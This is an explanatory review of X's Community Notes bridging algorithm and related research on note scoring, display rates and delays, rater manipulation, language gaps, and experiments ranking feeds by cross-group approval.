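In this simplified version, a note's helpfulness is the average of the two sides' approval rates minus 0.2, regardless of how many raters each side has. A note passes if the average is at least 60%. A note would just pass with approval from everyone on one side and 20% of the other, so it doesn't need a majority on each side.

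The penalties matter most when only one side has rated a note. Suppose all the raters are at +1 and all of them approve. The note's helpfulness and position must then add up to 0.8, but the ratings don't determine how to divide that total. Assigning all of it to helpfulness gives a penalty of 0.15 × 0.8² = 0.096. Assigning 0.13 to helpfulness and 0.67 to position gives a penalty of only 0.016. The model therefore uses the second split, and the note stays hidden.

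If people at −1 also approve of the note, its position can no longer explain the ratings. Moving the note towards +1 would raise the predicted ratings for people at +1 but lower them for people at −1. Only a higher helpfulness value fits approval from both sides, so the model assigns one despite the larger penalty.

With penalties, the mix of raters affects the score somewhat. If the penalties apply once per rating, and the mean and the raters' positions stay fixed, note B scores 0.52 when each side supplies half of the raters and 0.43 when one side supplies 90%. Note A scores 0.24 with the 90% majority. The note with approval rates of 100% and 20% now fails, at 0.35, even with equal numbers of raters from each side.

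### Whether the model picks better notes

Wojcik and colleagues compared the selection rules in a survey of Twitter users in December 2021. Some people saw a misleading post alone and others saw it with a note. People who saw notes selected by the majority rule were 22% less likely to agree with the post's claim than people who saw no note. For notes selected by matrix factorisation, the reduction was 41%. Both parties also found the notes selected by matrix factorisation more helpful than those selected by other methods, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans.

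The survey included only 38 notes, and Twitter used its results to choose among several algorithms. The algorithm that scores best in such a comparison often does so partly by chance, so the 41% is probably too high. A second survey in April 2022, with 46 new notes, found a reduction of 26%. It included notes slightly below the display threshold, which may have lowered the figure, and it did not test the majority rule again. The evidence that bridging selects more informative notes than a majority vote is therefore encouraging but limited.

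Twitter also ran an A/B test in which only some users saw the notes. Those users were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the noted posts. This is good evidence that displaying a note has this effect, but the same rule selected the notes for both groups, so the test can't measure how much bridging contributed.

### Before and after the switch

On 28 February 2022, Twitter replaced the majority rule with the bridging model and told contributors in a banner that a note's status would now depend on agreement between people who had disagreed before. In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) examined whether contributors changed their behaviour. They compared the eight months before the switch with the seven months after it, using 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors. These figures add the two periods together, so people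 active in both count twice.

Bertani and colleagues fitted the bridging model to each period. Before the switch, the estimated positions of contributors and notes formed two distinct clusters. Afterwards, the clusters became less distinct over several months, as we would expect if people gradually learned that one-sided notes no longer succeeded.

The researchers also looked at who approved of whose notes. They drew a positive link from one contributor to another if the first usually rated the second's notes as helpful, and a negative link if the first usually rated them as unhelpful. A single rating was not enough for a link. They then measured two things:

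- **Alignment** is how neatly the contributors divide into two camps, with positive links inside each camp and negative links between them. A computer searches for the division with the fewest links that break this pattern, then does the same after shuffling the positive and negative signs at random. If the shuffled networks have 100 such links on average and the real one has 26, alignment is 1 − 26/100 = 0.74.
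- **Antagonism** is the share of links that are negative.

Alignment fell from 0.740 to 0.649, while antagonism rose from 0.320 to 0.390. Contributors disapproved of each other more often, but their disapproval was less closely tied to which camp they belonged to. Bertani and colleagues suggest that negative ratings may have risen because of how contributors earn the right to write notes. Contributors must give ratings that match the notes' eventual status, and spotting a flaw in a note takes less effort than verifying its sources.

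Twitter switched everyone at once, so no group kept the old rule for comparison, and other changes in early 2022 could also have affected the results. The number of people rating notes roughly doubled, from 6,155 to 12,813. The topics of the notes changed too. Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2026), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, found that the share of notes about health declined from 2022 onwards, and Russia had invaded Ukraine four days before the switch. If contributors divided less neatly over the war than over vaccines, alignment would have fallen under either rule.

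Bertani and colleagues checked whether newcomers explained the change. The estimated positions still became less polarised among people who rated notes in both periods. Removing newcomers from the later network lowered alignment even further, to 0.620, and raised antagonism to 0.446. Newcomers are therefore unlikely to explain all of the change. However, the earlier network still included people who later left. If the most partisan contributors left, alignment could have fallen without anyone changing their behaviour.

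The confidence intervals don't settle this. The interval for the earlier alignment score is narrow, 0.739 to 0.741, but it accounts only for the randomness from shuffling the signs, not for the uncertainty about what else was happening at the time.

The study found no significant improvement in the notes themselves. Ten independent evaluators judged each of 160 notes, 80 from each period. The average score, the percentage who found a note helpful minus the percentage who did not, rose from 15.5 to 28.8, which means the average share who found a note helpful rose from about 58% to 64%. With so few notes, a difference this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.155).

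The researchers drew these notes at random, whether or not the system had rated them helpful. The comparison therefore tests whether contributors wrote better notes after the switch, not whether the bridging model chose better notes to display than the majority rule did.

### How many notes appear

When Bertani and colleagues applied both rules to the same notes, the bridging model, which requires agreement between opposed raters, left a larger share of them undecided.

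For the four years from January 2021, Mohammadi and colleagues counted 1.6 million notes on about a million posts. A note reached "helpful" status on just 13.55% of these posts. Of all the notes, 8.3% reached that status and 87.7% remained at "needs more ratings". Donald Trump's August 2023 post of his police mugshot attracted 90 notes, the most of any post in the data, but none reached "helpful" status.

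The 13.55% may be somewhat too low because X removes deleted posts and their notes from the public data. Authors are more likely to delete a post after a note appears under it, so the missing posts probably include many with displayed notes. Some undisplayed notes also aren't failures, because contributors wrote them to argue that a post is not misleading, and X doesn't display such notes.

More recent data are similar. Purnell (2026) analysed 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026 in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study for the R Street Institute, a think tank. About 9.6% were on display when he downloaded the data. The share was 8.9% for notes by people and 18.0% for notes by automated AI writers, which X began admitting in 2025. Among notes on political topics, it was 5.7% for people and 15.8% for AI.

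Part of the gap in success rate between human and AI writers comes from the kinds of notes they write. AI writers can only label posts as misleading, whereas people use about 18% of their notes to label posts as not misleading. Even if all the displayed human notes came from the other 82%, that group's success rate would be only about 11%. AI writers may also choose easier posts, so the figures don't prove that they would write better notes than people on the same posts.

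### How late they appear

Estimates of the delay vary widely, partly because researchers start the clock at different moments.

| Source | Period | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Mohammadi and colleagues | January 2021 to January 2025 | 26 hours on average |
| Razuvayevskaya and colleagues | January 2023 to May 2025 | 65.7 hours on average, from the post to the note's publication |
| Purnell, notes by people | September 2025 to March 2026 | Median 6.3 hours, average 20.4 hours, from writing the note to its first verdict |
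| Purnell, notes by AI | September 2025 to March 2026 | Median 6.0 hours, average 22.5 hours, from writing the note to its first verdict |

Bertani and colleagues describe the 26 hours as the time since the original post, while Mohammadi and colleagues also refer to it as the time since someone wrote the note. Purnell's figures don't show that notes now reach readers within six hours of a post, because they leave out the time before anyone writes a note and include verdicts of "not helpful". A few very slow notes also raise the averages well above the medians. In Purnell's data, one in ten verdicts took about 45 hours or more.

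Purnell found that the median time to a verdict fell from about 7.5 hours to about 5 during the seven months. The system may have become faster, but some of the drop could be due to when he downloaded the data. He did so on 23 March 2026, before the slowest of that month's notes had received a verdict, so the March median excludes them.

Delays of this length matter because posts spread quickly. Bertani and colleagues put the half-life of reposts at about six hours. If the number of reposts still to come halves every six hours, only about 5% remain after 26 hours. A note that appeared at that point and prevented 30% of later reposts, in line with Twitter's A/B test, would prevent only 1.5% of the total, compared with 15% if it appeared after six hours. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a study in which only 13.5% of helpful notes had appeared by the time their posts reached this half-life.

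### Attempts to publish more notes sooner

Since July 2024, users have been able to request a note on a post, and X alerts experienced writers once a post has enough requests. Chuai, Zhang and colleagues found that 53.6% of the English-language posts with at least five requests received a note. The requests seem to have prompted only a small share of these notes, but the notes they did prompt scored higher on helpfulness than others, partly because writers chose the more misleading posts.

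According to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions, X announced a pilot of a new scoring method in November 2025 after criticism that notes appeared too slowly. Faster decisions rest on fewer ratings, which could make mistakes more common. Even under the existing rules, a displayed note can later lose its status, a problem that Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) study in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*.

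Purnell suggests directing raters to notes by writers with a good record. He estimates that 7,040 AI notes were waiting only because too few people had rated them, and that 6,193 of these would be displayed if they got enough ratings. That would raise the share of AI notes displayed from 18.0% to 37.7%.

This projection is probably much too optimistic because it assumes that the waiting notes would do as well as those that already had a verdict, about 89% of which were "helpful". Purnell's verdicts leave out notes that the system had held back because their support came mostly from one side. By his figures, there were about 15,500 such AI notes, more than twice as many as were short of ratings. If we count them as unsuccessful, only 26% of the AI notes with enough ratings reached "helpful" status. At that rate, rating the remaining 7,040 would add about 1,800 displayed notes and raise the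 share to 24%. More ratings from the same side would not get the 15,500 notes displayed, because they would still need approval from the other side.

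## Weaknesses of agreement scores and their use in feeds

X's public data show how many notes stay hidden, but not how many of those should have appeared. To measure this, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) simulates ratings by invented raters with known positions on invented notes of known helpfulness, then runs X's published algorithm on those ratings.

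### Errors when ratings are sparse

Truong and colleagues found that the algorithm was highly accurate when 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes. It hid only 1.3% of the helpful notes, and 7.0% of the notes it displayed were unhelpful. They then simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, with ratings spread as unevenly as on X and the average rater rating fewer than 1% of the notes. In this simulation, the algorithm hid more than 40% of the helpful notes in every condition they tried, and more than 80% when raters differed greatly in leniency.

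Chance alone can hide a good note that has few ratings. Suppose 65% of people on each side would approve of a note, and it needs 60% approval to pass, as in the simplified version of the scoring model. It will fall short about 25% of the time with 20 ratings and about 6% of the time with 200.

When the simulated notes leaned strongly to either side, almost 80% of the displayed notes were unhelpful. This can happen even if the algorithm rejects most unhelpful notes. If 50 of 1,000 notes are helpful, and the algorithm displays 20 of them along with 76 of the 950 unhelpful ones, it has displayed just 8% of the unhelpful notes, but they make up 79% of the notes readers see.

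Truong and colleagues generated the ratings from the equation the algorithm assumes, which should favour the algorithm. However, X also has separate models for newer regions, certain topics and smaller language communities, so the exact percentages may not apply to the live system. Both kinds of error increased when people mostly rated notes from their own side and decreased when they mostly rated notes from the other side.

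Raters can also misuse the system deliberately. In the simulations, a small minority of dishonest raters could keep many helpful notes hidden, whether or not they coordinated. X filters out unreliable raters by checking their ratings against the verdicts on notes, but this fails if there are enough of these raters to sway the verdicts.

### Very active raters and disappearing notes

In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) analysed about 184 million ratings that 1.3 million people made between January 2021 and December 2025. The most active 20% of raters gave about 80% of the ratings. On notes about posts by Democratic and Republican accounts, the most active raters were also the most politically polarised.

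Nudo and colleagues then reran X's algorithm without the most active raters. When they left out ten of them, 4,587 of the 152,565 displayed notes, or 3%, lost their helpful status. This shows that many verdicts could easily change, but not that the ten raters had distorted them. Removing very active raters also removes a lot of data, and the researchers did not compare the result with that of removing the same number of ratings from randomly chosen people.

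Chuai and colleagues followed 437,396 notes up to July 2024. X displayed 43,782 of them, and 30.2% of those later lost their displayed status. Notes on posts about health or politics were more likely than others to lose it, while notes on posts about science or the economy were less likely.

Displaying a note attracts more raters. The number of ratings rose by 39% when a note appeared, and by 90% for notes that later disappeared. People who usually agreed with the note's author became more positive, and people who usually disagreed became more negative. Those who usually disagreed gave only 7.9% of the ratings in the four hours before and after display. But when Chuai and colleagues recalculated the scores without their ratings, the scores of notes that had disappeared rose the most.

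They conclude that polarised rating explains the disappearances better than poor quality does. But leaving out the most negative raters would raise almost any note's score, and a bridging score is supposed to count objections from the other side. Some notes may also have passed the threshold through lucky early ratings and fallen back as more came in. The data don't show which notes were unfairly attacked and which deserved to disappear.

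### Languages with few raters

Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, sorted 671,358 notes from September 2024 to June 2025 into 79 languages. Five languages accounted for over 90% of the notes. Among languages with more than 1,000 notes, the share of notes with helpful status ranged from 5.8% in Polish to 24.3% in Serbian, and was 7.8% in English. Of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, 42 had no helpful notes.

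Much of the disadvantage for small languages seems to come from a lack of ratings. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) found in *Two Fault Lines* that 7.8% of notes in Greek script had helpful status in June 2026 data, compared with 10.9% of all notes. But the median Greek note had only 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes. After they adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek share rose to 11.7%, and only one of ten language communities, Hindi, remained below the overall share. The adjustment is imperfect because displaying a note also brings in ratings.

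Notes that cite professional fact-checkers are more likely to have helpful status. Stewart and colleagues found that 12.7% of notes linking to a member of the International Fact-Checking Network had this status, compared with 8.1% of other notes. Only 3.2% of the notes they studied had such links. In Japanese, the share with helpful status was 25% for notes with these links and 12% for all notes, while Italian notes with these links did slightly worse than average. Fact-checkers may choose claims with clearer evidence, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

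Meta has been one of the fact-checkers' largest sources of income. In January 2025 it announced that it would replace its partnership with them in the United States with a notes system. If other platforms do the same, volunteers could lose some of the sources that help their notes win agreement.

### A second axis of disagreement

Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the scoring model to 212.9 million ratings of 2.3 million notes, giving every rater and note a position on two axes instead of one. They interpret the first as left–right politics and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets.

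To check whether the second axis was real, they hid 2% of the ratings in a smaller dataset and predicted them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.377 without any positions, 0.309 with one axis, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. A second axis learned from other topics also improved predictions for notes on COVID and Ukraine, so it does more than identify a note's subject. This test did not establish that the axis was the one they associate with institutional trust, so that label is less certain.

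Suppose a note cites a health agency, and half of the raters on each political side trust such agencies. If 90% of the trusting raters and 20% of the others approve of the note, 55% of each side approves. In the simplified model, its helpfulness is 0.55 − 0.2 = 0.35, so it stays hidden. A model with one political axis can't distinguish this note from one that 55% of every group approves of.

Andreou and Sirivianos found that, among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X displayed 71.5% of those that divided people least on a second axis, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most. Adding the second axis to X's model would not be enough on its own to get the hidden notes displayed, because the model rated their helpfulness low with or without it. X would also have to change its rule for displaying notes. Requiring agreement across both axes would hide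 more notes, while accepting agreement across either would display more.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

People can approve of a false note or reject a true one. In the simplified model, a true note that 95% of one side and 15% of the other approve of averages 55% and stays hidden. A false note that 65% of each side believes would appear.

Whether a note passes also depends on its topic. Andreou and Sirivianos found that 27.2% of notes about scams and fraud had helpful status, compared with 7.4% of those about elections and 6.3% of those about Israel and Gaza. Notes about scams may be somewhat more accurate, but they also win agreement more easily because people on both sides dislike scams. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, studied 1.9 million notes, using data on political positions in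 13 countries. Their title attributes the lack of notes on polarising posts to the system's design. Stewart and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, in which 74% of accurate notes on election misinformation did not win enough agreement.

However, the notes that pass seem to be mostly accurate. Chuai and colleagues cite a 2024 study of notes on COVID vaccines as evidence that the algorithm selects accurate notes, and Stewart and colleagues accept this for at least some subjects. Chuai and colleagues also cite experiments in which the combined judgements of small, politically balanced groups came close to those of professional fact-checkers. Raters also seem to care about evidence. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a study in which notes with an external link had 2.33 times higher odds of being rated helpful.

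These findings are compatible. If contributors write 100 accurate notes and 20 inaccurate ones, and the system displays 26 of the accurate notes and one inaccurate note, then 96% of the displayed notes are accurate even though 74% of the accurate ones stay hidden. Readers can trust most of the notes they see, but a post without a note isn't necessarily accurate. Some readers may still assume it is. Andreou and Sirivianos cite an experiment in which warnings on some false headlines made headlines without warnings seem more accurate.

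### Ranking posts by approval across groups

A feed could also use agreement between opposed groups to decide which posts get attention. Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn argued for this approach, called bridging-based ranking, in *Bridging Systems* (2023). Its goal, as quoted in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), is to "increase mutual understanding and trust across divides".

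Engagement rankings reward strong reactions and so often favour divisive posts. Ranking by approval from opposed groups should favour posts whose authors considered how the other side would read them. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) credits Ovadya and Thorburn with evidence that comments with such approval tend to be less toxic and more informative than comments selected purely for engagement. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that ranking by approval would improve what people write or how they feel about each other.

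The simplest version scores a comment by its lowest approval rate among the groups. Another multiplies the groups' approval rates. The table compares both with a plain average for three invented comments.

| Comment | Approval in group 1 | Approval in group 2 | Average | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% | 0.09 |
| Q | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0.16 |
| R | 70% | 30% | 50% | 30% | 0.21 |

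Ranking by the average puts Q last, while ranking by the lowest rate puts Q first. Ranking by the product puts R first, because strong approval in one group can partly make up for weak approval in the other. The operator also has to choose the groups. If it groups people only by party, a post can score well even when people within each party disagree about it based on how much they trust institutions.

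Approval rates are harder to measure in a feed, where a post may reach mostly people who already agree with its author. The first few likes from people who usually disagree with the author are weak evidence of its wider appeal, and if the post ranks low, it may never get more. Ranking by the lowest approval rate could also push down posts that matter a lot to a small group but don't interest anyone else.

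X began testing a way to identify posts with broad approval in June 2025. According to Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025), X would ask a small number of Community Notes contributors in the United States to rate posts selected based on early likes. They could say, for example, whether a post was funny or helped to unify people on a polarising subject. X planned to use their answers to develop an open-source algorithm for finding posts liked by people with different perspectives.

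According to Social Media Today, X said the ratings would not affect a post's reach during the trial but might later help to spotlight posts. The trial could therefore show whether X can find such posts, but not how promoting them in a feed would affect attitudes or engagement.

### Experiments that rank by a model's judgement

Researchers outside the platforms can't easily see who liked what, so they have tested feeds in which a model judges each post's text. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024; revised version in *Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder X feeds for a week before the 2024 US election. A language model checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four.

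In an experiment with 727 people, moving posts flagged as hostile down the feed raised warmth towards the other party by 2.11 degrees on a 100-degree scale (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). In a second experiment, with 529 people, adding such posts lowered warmth by 2.48 degrees (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 4.79). Engagement did not change significantly, but the experiments were too small to rule out a meaningful loss. People shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of what they saw, compared with 4.96% in the control group, a drop of about a sixth that would matter to a platform if it were real.

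Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger test with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X. It lasted six months, around the same election, and compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives:

- **Uprank Bridging** promoted posts and comments that a classifier found compassionate, curious or well reasoned.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** also demoted insults, moral outrage and similar content.
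- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced political posts with ones that defied expectations of Democrats or Republicans.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both parties to value.
- **Add News** inserted posts from 95 reliable news sources with varied political leanings.

Across all five, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Stray and colleagues say this equals about two and a half years of the long-term rise in US polarisation. They found no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other side or support for political violence.

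The evidence for reduced polarisation is moderate. The result was only just significant (p < 0.05), and it was one of ten main outcomes. All five alternatives pointed in the same direction, but they shared a control group, so if that group became more polarised by chance, all five would look effective. Piccardi and colleagues' similar result makes chance a less likely explanation. However, earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram with chronological feeds, fewer reshares or fewer like-minded sources did not reduce polarisation.

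Of the five alternatives, only *Add News* and the version that promoted bridging posts and demoted toxic ones had significant individual effects on polarisation. *Diverse Approval*, the closest to Ovadya and Thorburn's proposal, had no significant effect on polarisation. It also reduced time spent on X, although the average across all five alternatives was an increase of 0.32 minutes a day on X, compared with decreases of 0.37 on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit.

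These results don't show how a feed based on real approval from both parties would perform. Diverse Approval asked GPT-4o-mini to rate, from 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Democrat and an average Republican would find each post. A post needed at least 3 from both, and the lower rating became its score. Stray and colleagues did not systematically check these predictions against real Democrats' and Republicans' reactions. The replacement posts also came from a common pool of news outlets, civil society groups and politicians, so people may have spent less time on X because they missed posts suited to their interests.

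A model can score a new post immediately, without waiting for votes that earlier vote counts or the post's position may have swayed. But it may rely on stereotypes about what each party likes, or reward a polite tone even when the two sides still disagree. Stray and colleagues dropped one classifier meant to detect nuance because it mostly responded to a comment's length. Real votes can reveal agreement that a model would not predict, though two opposed groups may also agree because both are hostile to a third.

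Reducing polarisation may also make a feed less pleasant. Across the five alternatives, people's reported experience on the platforms was slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes* caused most of the decline, perhaps because they inserted upsetting news or unwelcome opinions from accounts that people had not chosen to follow. The version that promoted bridging posts and demoted toxic ones only reordered the posts and comments already in the feed, and it reduced polarisation without a significant decline in experience.
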